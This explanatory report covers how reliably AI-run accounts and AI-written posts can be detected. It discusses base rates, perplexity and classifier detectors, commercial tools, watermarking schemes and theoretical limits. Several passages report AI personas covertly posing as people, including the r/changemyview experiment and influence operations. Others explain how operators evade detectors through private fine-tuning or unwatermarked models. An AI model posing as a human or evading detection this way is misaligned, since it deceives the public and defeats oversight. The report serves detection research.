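# How reliably machine-generated participants in online discourse can be detected

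## What is a machine-generated participant, and how is detection measured?

A machine-generated participant is an account or contributor in an online discussion whose messages come from software rather than from the person they appear to come from. They post on social networks, reply under news articles and join arguments in forums. Some sell things, and others serve influence operations, which are organised and usually covert efforts to shape public opinion or debate. For most of the history of social media, the software could do little more than repeat prepared messages. Language models, which are programs that learn to write fluent text from very large amounts of existing text, can now reply to strangers in context while keeping up an invented personality.

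Platforms, researchers and ordinary users all try to tell machine-generated participants from people, but it is hard to say how many such participants there are. Reddit, a network of discussion forums, removes around 100,000 accounts a day according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), but some of those accounts may have been run by people. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of the webpages in a large public web archive in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, but this figure counts webpages, not participants in online discussion. A better figure would require an agreed definition of a machine-generated participant, which researchers do not have.

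### Kinds of participant

An automated account, or bot, is an account on which software controls the posting, whether or not the software also writes the text. The simplest bots follow a script. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) audits the collections of Twitter accounts on which researchers train bot detectors. One of those collections consists of spam accounts that promoted a single candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election.

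A language model can replace the script. In 2025, members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, learned that researchers had secretly been running AI accounts there. The accounts posted over 1,700 comments under invented personas, including abuse survivors, according to *Reddit will tighten verification to keep out human-like AI bots*, a news story on the site of the Italian coworking company Nana Bianca. The trade publication Global Dating Insights identifies the experiment as a University of Zurich study.

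People can run fake accounts without software. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation, used people to run an influence operation on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "human-driven botnet", which shows how loosely even specialists use the word bot. The older term for a fake persona with a person behind it is sockpuppet. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (2020) argues that sockpuppets persuade better than bots, because a person can win trust one conversation at a time while bots can only flood a platform with content. That distinction made sense in 2020 but has weakened now that software can hold one-to-one conversations too.

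Other participants are AI-assisted writers, real people who use a language model to draft, translate or polish their own messages. Santiago Schnell, a mathematical scientist, is one example. In *Who Wrote This?* (2026), his paper on AI-text detection, he reports that a model proposed early structures and titles and generated parts of the early drafts. He chose the problem, checked the literature, corrected the mathematics and rewrote most of the sections.

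Some bots are openly identified as bots. Since 31 March 2026, Reddit has put an [App] label on the profiles of registered automated accounts so that users know they are dealing with software.

Many accounts fall between these types. Researchers have called them cyborgs since at least 2010, but as *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) points out, no one has settled how much automation turns a person into a cyborg, or how much human attention turns a bot into one. A broadcaster's account that posts headlines automatically and is occasionally checked by an editor could be called a bot or a cyborg. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) excludes human spammers and trolls from social bots, while some of the research it reviews counts sockpuppets as bots. The definitions in *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, range from any automated account on a social network to only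 those that imitate human behaviour. As a result, two studies that both report a share of "bots" may have counted different kinds of account.

### Written by AI, automated, deceptive

A detector is a program that scores how likely a text or an account is to be machine-made. It can work from the text alone, or from features of the account such as its age, posting rhythm and number of followers. It can also compare many accounts and look for activity so similar that independent people are unlikely to have produced it. Schroeder and colleagues write that the main difficulty with comparing accounts is that genuine grassroots campaigns are also coordinated and also come in bursts.

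Features of the text are evidence of whether an AI wrote it, and features of the account are evidence of whether software runs it. Neither is enough to establish whether anyone is being deceived, which depends on the account's claimed identity and what readers have been told.

| Participant | Written by AI? | Automated? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | Usually not; a person wrote the messages | Yes | Often |
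| Account run by a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it poses as a person |
| Human-run fake account | Possibly | No | Yes |
| AI-assisted writer | In part | No | Not about who is speaking |
| Openly labelled bot | Possibly | Yes | No |

Reddit's policy distinguishes AI-written posts from automated accounts. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, chief executive Steve Huffman has no plans for now to act against AI-written posts that real people share. He wants to be sure there is "a real, live human" behind the account, and users may have to verify this if their account shows signs of automation. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) ran an AI-text detector over material that campaigns had published under their own names. The detector can correctly flag such material as AI-generated without showing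 whether a bot posted it.

Schnell describes a series of findings, each tempting to infer from the one before: a text resembles machine output, a machine probably produced it, a particular person used a machine, and that person broke a rule. Each step needs evidence beyond what supported the previous one, and a text detector can help with the first two at most.

Studies disagree about whether "written by AI" covers a post that a person wrote and a model then edited. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) counts a flag on a lightly polished human text as a false alarm, while Visokay and colleagues count AI-edited pages among the positives they want to find. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the study classified AI-edited text.

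### Error rates and thresholds

Two rates describe a detector's performance. The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of machine-generated items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of human items that it wrongly flags, and specificity is 100% minus that rate.

Both numbers depend on the threshold, the score above which someone decides to treat the output as a positive finding. A lower threshold catches more machines but also wrongly flags more people. As long as some human writing scores like machine writing, no threshold eliminates both missed machines and false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran commercial detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before the release of ChatGPT, so practically every flag had to be a mistake. At the strict setting, the detectors made very few mistakes. For one of them,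 counting "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepting less confident verdicts raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine-made item scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every machine-made item scores higher than every human one.

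AUROC is convenient, but it tends to overstate how well a detector would work in practice. It averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all human text, while a platform has to choose one. Visokay and colleagues relied mainly on an open detector with an AUROC of 0.939 on a standard test collection, and no other open detector they tried scored above 0.871. But when they set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of a sample of human text, their main detector caught 72.0% of the fully machine-written English texts in that collection, and one of the others caught 72.7%.

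### What a flag is worth

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts and machines run 2% of them. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all items examined that are machine-made. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 180 of the 200 machine-run accounts and 490 of the 9,800 accounts run by people, for a total of 670. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are machine-made, would be 180/670, or 27%, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

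In general,

precision = (true positive rate × base rate) / (true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

Before the test, the odds that a given account is a machine are 1 to 49. The detector flags 90% of machines and 5% of people, so a flag multiplies the odds by 18, raising them to 18 to 49. The flag is strong evidence, but the account is still more likely human than not.

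| Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.5% | 180 | 49 | 79% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% keeps the 180 correct flags and removes nine-tenths of the wrong ones, which raises precision to 79%. Improving the true positive rate helps very little, since a detector that caught all 200 machines but still flagged 5% of people would have a precision of 29%. The false positive rate therefore matters most when machines are rare. It matters less when they are common, and at a base rate of 20% the original detector reaches a precision of 82%.

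Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even when a detector misses every machine-generated participant. If 2% of participants are machine-generated, a detector that never flags anyone is 98% accurate.

Published precision figures therefore don't transfer well to populations with a different share of bots. *MAG-Bot* (2026) tests its bot detectors on 421 bots and 164 humans, a base rate of 72%. The detector from the worked example would have a precision of about 98% on that mix, and one that flagged everybody would have a precision of 72%. Live platforms presumably have a much lower share of bots, though nobody outside them can say for certain. Hays and colleagues recount that when Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter, the company put bots at under 5% of its monetisable users and Musk said the true number was much higher. Even at 5%, only about half of the example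 detector's flags would be correct.

A detector's score needs the same caution. Schnell observes that "98% AI-generated" may be a rescaled model output, a ranking against some reference collection or the fraction of sentences that look machine-made, though readers will naturally take it for a 98% chance that a machine wrote the text. To be a real probability, the score would have to account for the base rate, which differs from one classroom or forum to the next.

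### From flags to a head count

Often the question is how many machines there are, and nobody needs to know which accounts they are. Counting flags gives the wrong answer, since in the example the detector flags 6.7% of accounts when the truth is 2%. The error is correctable, however, because the flagged share is a mixture of two known pieces:

flagged share = true positive rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

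Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

With the example's numbers, this gives (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1.7/85 = 2%, the true base rate. Epidemiologists use this formula to correct disease surveys and call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%.

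The standard error on that 2.4% was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the study that measured the test's errors included only 32 people without HIV. Low prevalence makes the formula very sensitive to the false positive rate. In the platform example, suppose the analyst believes this rate is 5%. If it is really 4%, the detector flags 5.7% of accounts and the formula returns 0.8%. If it is 6%, the formula returns 3.2%. If it is 3%, the formula returns a negative number, so the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong.

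The formula also breaks down when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, because the denominator is then zero. Such a detector flags the same share of items however many machines there are. This can happen, or nearly happen, in practice. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) mixed human-written and AI-written sentences from academic papers in known proportions and ran ready-made detectors over them. One detector labelled nearly everything AI and another very little, and neither share changed much with the true proportion.

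Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the same correction, with two detectors and false positive rates that vary by language, text length and type of site. For the period before language models were on the market, the raw count of flags gives an estimate of AI text well above their corrected one. All such corrections need error rates that hold for the population under study, and measuring those rates requires knowing which items are human.

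### The shortage of ground truth

Ground truth is independent knowledge of which items are human and which are machine-made. Live platforms offer little of it because a finished post carries no record of how it was produced, operators of covert accounts do not identify themselves, and platforms keep their detection systems and data private. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, there was no public, manually labeled dataset of confirmed accounts run by language models. That study used English-language Twitter accounts from 2017 and 2018, and La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, trained their detectors on collections from 2011, 2017 and 2020. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes for ground truth, each with its own bias.

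The most common substitute is human judgement, where experts or paid crowdworkers look at an account and label it bot or human. Hays and colleagues note that annotators tend to agree with one another, though this does not make their labels correct, and cite evidence that people are more likely to label an account a bot when they disagree with its opinions. Some datasets discard accounts on which annotators disagree, which very likely removes the hardest cases.

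Researchers have also bought fake followers from online vendors, set up decoy accounts to attract spammers, and confirmed humans by having them solve a CAPTCHA. These labels are more reliable, but the accounts come from narrow parts of the platform, and a detector can learn what is peculiar to those parts instead of how people and machines differ. Hays and colleagues found that a single yes/no question could separate bots from humans in one of the most widely used collections with 98% accuracy. One question that works is whether the account has posted the word "earthquake", because the collection's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. For each of ten collections, they then trained a model on the other nine and tested it on that one. In seven cases, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on bots and on humans) was between 0.52 and 0.62, where guessing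 gives 0.5. The three better results came from collections that overlapped with others or shared their methods.

Platform suspensions are an imperfect source of labels, even though platforms see data that outsiders do not. A platform suspends only the accounts it catches, and for many reasons besides automation. Mach

ine accounts that it misses are labeled "human" in the test data, so a detector that reproduces the suspensions perfectly may just miss the same accounts.

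Researchers who generate the machine posts themselves can be certain that a machine wrote them, but not that they resemble the ones in circulation. *When Detection Fails* (2025) assumes that a competent operator would fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on real social media posts to copy their style, and would never release it for defenders to study. Many test collections are built less carefully. Two of the main ones available to Visokay and colleagues hold mostly text from models of the 2023 generation. Their main detector caught between 66% and 100% of the English AI text in collections it had not been trained on, depending on the collection. Including a collection that overlapped with its training data would have made the detector look better than it is and made the final estimate of AI text on the web about 20% too low.

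Posting dates can substitute for verified human authorship, since almost anything posted before language models came into wide use must be human. Every flag on such text therefore counts as a false positive. Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* and found considerable false positives among leading detectors. Visokay and colleagues did the same with webpages archived between 2019 and 2021. Their main detector, whose threshold should have produced 1% false positives, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The flags clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. To check that the flags were errors, they ran a stronger commercial detector over 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the first detector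 had flagged.

Old posts contain no machine-generated text, so they can be used to measure only how often a detector wrongly flags human writing. The true positive rate still has to be measured on generated samples. People may also write differently in 2026 than they did in 2021, which is why Visokay and colleagues allow their error rates to change after the date of the last old pages.

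## How well can AI-written posts be recognised from their text?

Platforms hold login records and posting histories, but researchers, volunteer moderators and other users often have only the text of a post. They can measure how predictable the words are to a language model, train a classifier on known examples, pay for a commercial detector, or look for a watermark that the AI provider added. All of these methods need a certain amount of text, and online messages tend to be short. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) collected 73,521 real messages from Reddit and Telegram for *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, and these averaged 156 characters, or roughly 25 words of English.

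### How predictable the words are

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually a likely one. A similar model therefore also assigns high probabilities to most tokens in machine text, while human text contains more tokens that the model finds improbable.

Perplexity turns this into a number. The detector runs the text through a language model, notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms over all n tokens:

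perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log p).

A text's perplexity is 4 if every token has a probability of 1/4, and 50 if every token has a probability of 1/50. Low perplexity is evidence that a machine wrote the text.

Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, is a poor detector on its own because it depends on the subject as well as the author. A cookie notice is predictable whoever wrote it. If a chatbot is asked for a limerick about medieval tax law, it will use many words that are improbable without the prompt, which the detector doesn't have.

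Binoculars, a detector that Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this with a pair of closely related models. One model scores the text in the usual way. The detector then works out what score the other model's own predictions would get, on average, at the same points in the same passage, and takes the ratio:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text / expected log-perplexity of the second model's predictions.

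An unusual subject makes both the text and a model's own output less predictable, so the ratio stays about the same. A low ratio means the text is about as predictable as a model's own output would be in that context. The detector flags any text whose ratio is below a threshold. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.85.

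Fast-DetectGPT, also from 2024, compares the text with other wordings that the model could have produced. The model's probabilities at each position describe the alternatives, so the detector can calculate the average log-probability of those alternative wordings (μ) and their spread (σ) in one pass. Its score is

(log-probability of the text − μ) / σ.

Machine text tends to score well above the alternatives, while human text scores close to their average. DetectGPT, an older method, made the same comparison by generating many altered copies of each passage, which was much slower.

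Neither method needs labelled examples of AI writing for training, but both need examples to set the threshold. Fast-DetectGPT works best when it can use the model that wrote the text, but investigators of a covert account rarely know which model that was.

Short texts are a bigger obstacle. One slang word or unusual name can shift a detector's average word score a long way in a 25-word comment, but hardly matters in a 500-word essay. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested two detectors on their Reddit and Telegram messages and measured an AUROC of 0.665 for Binoculars and 0.681 for Fast-DetectGPT, where 0.5 is chance. Both scored about 0.62 on messages of up to 50 characters and 0.78 on messages over 150, all too low for a platform to act on. Both also did worse on text from the larger of the two models that wrote the fake messages.

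### Classifiers trained on examples

A classifier learns to distinguish human from machine text using examples whose origin its developers know. The simplest kind uses features that people choose, such as sentence length or variety of vocabulary. More often, developers fine-tune a small existing language model to output the probability that a text is machine-made. The model then learns its own features, including ones that people would not have thought of.

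Trokhymovych and colleagues trained a classifier on hand-picked features and also fine-tuned neural networks. For each real message, they had two openly available models write a reply at the same point in the discussion, imitating the person who had posted there. This produced 263,594 pairs of human and machine text in 17 languages. On messages from people who were not in the training data, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.858 and the best network reached 0.969. Even on messages of up to 50 characters, the network reached 0.920, far above what the predictability scores achieved.

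But like the bot detectors that Hays and colleagues tested, these classifiers do worse on data from outside their training collections. When the researchers tested the same network on Fox8-23, a set of Twitter accounts whose messages had revealed them to be AI-run, its AUROC fell to 0.714. Two classifiers that other teams had trained did worse. One fell from 0.999 on data like its training data to 0.620 on Fox8-23, and the other fell from 0.974 to 0.582.

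A platform can reduce the problem by continually collecting fresh examples. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that does this for posts containing text, images and video. It now helps to decide what some social media platforms recommend. They report that user engagement improved, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many machine posts the classifier caught or how many human posts it wrongly demoted.

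### Commercial detectors

Companies such as Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai sell access to detectors and keep most of the workings private. The best detectors are now very good on long texts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) assembled 36,427 documents from 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other prose. Pangram 4.1 recognised 97% of the fully AI-written documents and flagged none of the 9,687 English documents that the researchers trusted to be human-written.

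General-purpose AI models have caught up with these specialised products. Gemini 4 Carbon, given one document and simply asked who wrote it, also recognised 97% of the AI documents and mislabelled only one of the 9,687 human documents. This ability is recent. When models had to label a smaller sample of 860 documents as human or AI, GPT-4o scored 55% in 2024 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94% in 2026. General-purpose models are also cheaper. The researchers put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram.

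The near-zero false positive rate may not hold in a comment section. The documents averaged 751 words, and the researchers left out non-English texts and others they suspected of containing machine translation or AI-written summaries. This was sensible for measuring errors, but it makes the sample cleaner than ordinary online text. One of the researchers also works at Pangram. When Gemini 4 Carbon read 812 newer news articles that Pangram had classed as human, it flagged 0.5% of them as AI-written, though some of those may have been.

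Smaller tests also favour the commercial tools. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and both tools classified all 400 correctly. Zero errors on 200 human texts is still compatible with a true false positive rate of about 1.5%, which would mean many people wrongly flagged on a large platform. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* ranked seven detectors, with Pangram first at an overall score of 0.982, followed by GPTZero at 0.909 and Originality.ai at 0.897. Originality.ai caught more AI text than its rank suggests, but it also flagged more human text.

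Detectors perform worse in languages other than English. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of the non-English AI texts in their test collection, while their open detector caught 36.3%.

Detection accuracy also drops on short passages, by an amount that depends on the detector. *SnapJudge* (2026) presents detectors for mathematical and scientific writing and compares them with Pangram 4, with each threshold set to flag 0.1% of human text. The new detectors caught more than 88% of AI-written prose passages below 100 words, while Pangram 4's detection rate depended much more on length. This suggests that detectors designed for short text can outperform today's products. But scientific prose is more uniform than Reddit arguments, so the same approach would probably work less well on Reddit.

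Light AI editing mostly escapes detection. In one *SnapJudge* test, a model polished a tenth of the sentences in human texts, and the best of six detectors, which had been trained specifically on AI-edited text, flagged 6.1% of the texts. After major polishing, the same detector was again the best and flagged 65.1%. Binoculars flagged 3.4% and 18.2%, respectively. These misses may not matter much for finding machine-generated participants, but they matter to anyone who treats an unflagged text as proof that no AI was involved.

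Detectors can sometimes also identify which company's model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For eight other developers, the two detectors were right at most 35% of the time, and they usually mistook text from the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude's. An investigator trying to identify a covert operator's model will therefore probably get only weak evidence if the operator uses one of the many models from other developers.

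### Watermarks

Perplexity scores and classifiers rely on traces that a model leaves by accident. A provider can also watermark the text by steering the model's random choices between tokens to form a pattern that can be detected with a secret key.

The watermarking scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 is the easiest to follow. Before the model picks each token, a function of a key and the previous token splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The program slightly raises the probability of every green token, and the model then picks as usual. The lists change at every step, so readers notice nothing. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens in a text. Text written without the key contains green tokens only as often as expected by chance.

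If the green list always contains a share γ of the vocabulary, and a text of T tokens contains G green ones, the evidence for a watermark is

z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ)).

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what is expected by chance, and the bottom is the standard deviation, which is how much that number normally varies by chance.

If half the vocabulary is green and the watermark makes 70% of the model's tokens green, a 40-token post (about 30 English words) will have 28 green tokens on average, compared with 20 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 3.2, so z is about 2.5. A 200-token text will have 140 on average, compared with 100 by chance, and the standard deviation is 7.1, so z is about 5.7. The longer text has a higher z, even though the watermark is equally strong, because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to length while the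 standard deviation grows only with the square root of length.

*Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses a common threshold of 4. A text in which 70% of tokens are green reaches it at 100 tokens. A 40-token post would need 33 green tokens.

A platform could lower the threshold to 2.5 to catch short posts, but then it would also flag some human posts. A 40-token human post has a 0.83% chance of containing the 28 or more green tokens needed to reach it, so about 8,300 in every million such posts would be wrongly flagged. The usual conversion from z-score to probability gives only 0.57%, because it approximates the distribution of the count with a smooth curve. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that the z-score gives more false positives than it should. Repeated phrases also cause errors, since the same pair of tokens gets the same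 colour each time. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), which studies whether watermark detectors keep to their claimed false positive rates, counts each pair once and uses exact probabilities.

A provider could make short posts easier to detect by pushing the model harder towards green tokens. But *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains that a very strong push makes the model choose only green tokens, which makes the writing worse.

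The watermarks that companies use avoid changing the model's overall preferences. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and holds a tournament between them, with scores from the key deciding the winners. Anthropic uses a version of this method, described in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The key settles choices that would otherwise be random, such as whether the weather was "overcast" or "grey". When only one word will do, as after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", that word carries no mark. Factual text and computer code therefore carry a fainter watermark than chatty prose of the same length.

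In some watermarks, the key fixes the choice of the next word so completely that a model tends to repeat itself when the same context recurs. OpenAI's textGrain keeps a set amount of real randomness, which its designers call an entropy budget. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), this preserves the model's probabilities and reduces repetition, but makes the watermark harder to detect.

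### Who watermarks text now

Three of the largest AI providers now mark the text their models produce. Google has marked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Anthropic marks the output of every Claude model released since 2 August 2026, worldwide, and users can't turn the mark off. It has also added the mark to older models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, though some of these don't carry it reliably under all developer settings. OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026 that it was extending its marking of AI content to text in the European Union. According to a guide by the proofreading company Vappingo, this covers eligible output from ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and business customers elsewhere can opt in.

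The recent change is mainly due to the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. About 190 organisations signed the accompanying code of practice. China has required labels on AI-generated content, including text, under a 2025 national standard (summarised in Future of Life Institute, 2025). Those labels are visible to readers, so they help only when the person posting leaves them in place.

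Checking for a watermark is harder than adding one, and an ordinary reader has no way to check a suspicious comment. Each company has its own key, so one company's detector can't recognise another's text. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) concludes that no marking method will work across providers unless they agree on one. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and similar groups, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI's is not public, so researchers had to rebuild it from a technical report for *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*

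Even with a universal detector, a watermark would be weak evidence of deception. A person who writes in Polish and posts Claude's English translation produces fully marked text, because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that proofreading may be enough to trigger detection, while Anthropic expects that a few corrections will often not be enough. A mark shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, and its absence doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

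Watermarking's greater weakness is that covert operators can choose their tools. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, pointed out that watermarking prevents misuse only if every major model has it, since adversaries can otherwise switch to one that doesn't. Anyone who runs a downloadable model themselves controls how it picks tokens and can leave the watermark out. Watermarks will probably catch careless spammers who paste from a popular chatbot, and they give honest users a way to disclose AI use, but an influence operation with a modest budget has little reason to produce marked text.

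### When the operator has a private model

*When Detection Fails*, by Hillary Dawkins, Kathleen Fraser and Svetlana Kiritchenko of the National Research Council of Canada, tests how well AI-written posts can be detected when the operator fine-tunes a model on real posts and keeps it private. The researchers generated 505,159 English posts on 11 disputed topics, including abortion, Brexit, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They used two OpenAI models and two of Meta's open Llama models, as released and after fine-tuning. For comparison, they took 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022, 1,000 per topic.

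They then trained a classifier on posts from the same source as those it would judge, an advantage no real investigator would have. They also tested off-the-shelf detectors and asked people to judge posts. Half the posts in each detector test were AI-written, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Who or what judged the posts | Accuracy on GPT-4o as released | Accuracy on privately fine-tuned GPT-4o |
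|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on posts from the same source | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, default threshold | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Detectors that had learned the style of the released version of GPT-4o could easily spot its posts, which were longer than people's and used far more emojis. After fine-tuning, both differences nearly disappeared, and GPTZero did no better than chance. The trained classifier was still 71.6% accurate. But if it were equally accurate on human and machine posts, and 2% of a forum's posts were machine-made, only about 5% of the posts it flagged would be machine-made.

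Knowing which model the operator started from did not help much. Classifiers trained on a released model's posts were right only 50% to 56% of the time on posts from its fine-tuned versions. The researchers also trained classifiers on posts from close relatives of the target, which they had built from the same starting point with larger or smaller amounts of the same data. For one of the small Llama models, training on a relative's posts instead of the target's own lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 78.2%. Investigators of a real campaign would know far less about the model they faced.

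Human readers also struggled to recognise AI-written tweets. The researchers recruited 250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to sort tweets into human and AI-generated. After the researchers removed unreliable answers, people were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from GPT-4o as released and 53.9% when they came from the fine-tuned version. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0007), so fine-tuning made the posts harder to recognise for people as well as for software. Both rates are so close to chance that a reader's guess about a single tweet is very weak evidence.

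The study covered only English posts imitating Twitter, used generating models from 2024, and did not test Pangram. The researchers did nothing to evade detectors beyond making the posts realistic, so a determined operator might evade them more often, though newer detectors might also catch more posts. The 2026 tests don't show which of these effects is larger for short posts. Trokhymovych and colleagues used real discussions and more recent models, but no commercial detector or fine-tuned generator. Desai and colleagues used the newest models and the best detectors, but on documents about 30 times as long as a typical comment. The evidence suggests that a well-matched classifier can often detect a short post from an ordinary chatbot, but that short posts from private models usually can't be detected.

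### Is there a limit in principle?

Sadasivan and colleagues proved that detectors can improve only up to a limit, which depends on how much human and machine text differ.

Total variation (TV) measures the distance between the distributions of machine-written and human-written posts. For any set of posts, such as all posts that contain an emoji, a machine's post and a person's post each have some probability of belonging to it. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if machines write exactly as people do, and 1 if no post could have come from both.

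The posts that a detector flags are also a set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Drawing this ceiling on the ROC curve and calculating the area under it gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine posts is 0.2, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.5 + TV − TV²/2 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches at most 21% of machine posts. Better engineering can't raise these limits, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

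The proof is sound, and the dispute is about the size of the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved, since a better language model is a better imitator of human text. They had some evidence from an artificial language where they could calculate TV exactly, in which larger networks came closer to the true distribution. Estimates for the four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, showed the same pattern. They acknowledged that nobody can measure the true TV between human and machine writing, because there are too many possible texts.

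Detectors' results do give a lower limit on TV, however, because a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate can't exceed it. Pangram's 97% true positive rate, with almost no false positives, means that TV was at least about 0.97 for the long documents in that test. The models that wrote them were far more capable than GPT-2, so greater ability has not by itself made machine text indistinguishable from human text. Companies train their chatbots to be helpful and polite, which seems to give them a recognisable style that a pure imitator of human writing would lack. Fine-tuning on real posts removes much of that style. For the private GPT-4o posts, the 71.6% accuracy implies a TV of at least 0.43. The true value could be higher, which would leave room for a better detector, but the test can't show whether it is.

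### Pooling many posts from one account

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the formula that limits a detector's AUROC according to the TV between machine and human text, but objected to applying it to one text at a time. An investigator who suspects a Twitter account can usually read many of its posts. If the posts are independent and machine and human writing differ at all, the TV between a collection of machine posts and a collection of human posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The ceiling on AUROC rises with it, so enough posts will reveal the difference.

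A test that flags 60% of machine posts and 40% of human posts is nearly useless on a single post. But if we run it on 101 independent posts from the same account, and call the account a machine when more than half are flagged, we will be right about 98% of the time, whether the account belongs to a machine or a person.

The number of posts needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text, so halving that distance quadruples the number. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a version of this result for posts that resemble one another. Such posts each add less new information, so more of them are needed. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

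Pooling messages also improves detection on real accounts. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of each Fox8-23 account's messages, the AUROC of their best classifier for that task rose from 0.720 for single messages to 0.989 for whole accounts. About 20 messages per account were enough to reach 0.97. Binoculars rose only from 0.550 to 0.688, so pooling helps a weak detector much less than a good one. The researchers warn that Fox8-23 makes detection look easier than it is, since its accounts had already revealed themselves and date from before AI writing was as good as it is now. They also advise against banning accounts automatically based on such scores.

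Pooling a person's posts improves detection less in practice than in theory, mainly because those posts are not independent draws from human writing in general. Pooling averages out random errors on individual posts, but someone who writes formally, or in a second language, does so in every post. If the detector misclassifies that style as machine-written, analysing 100 of the person's posts makes it more confident in the same mistake.

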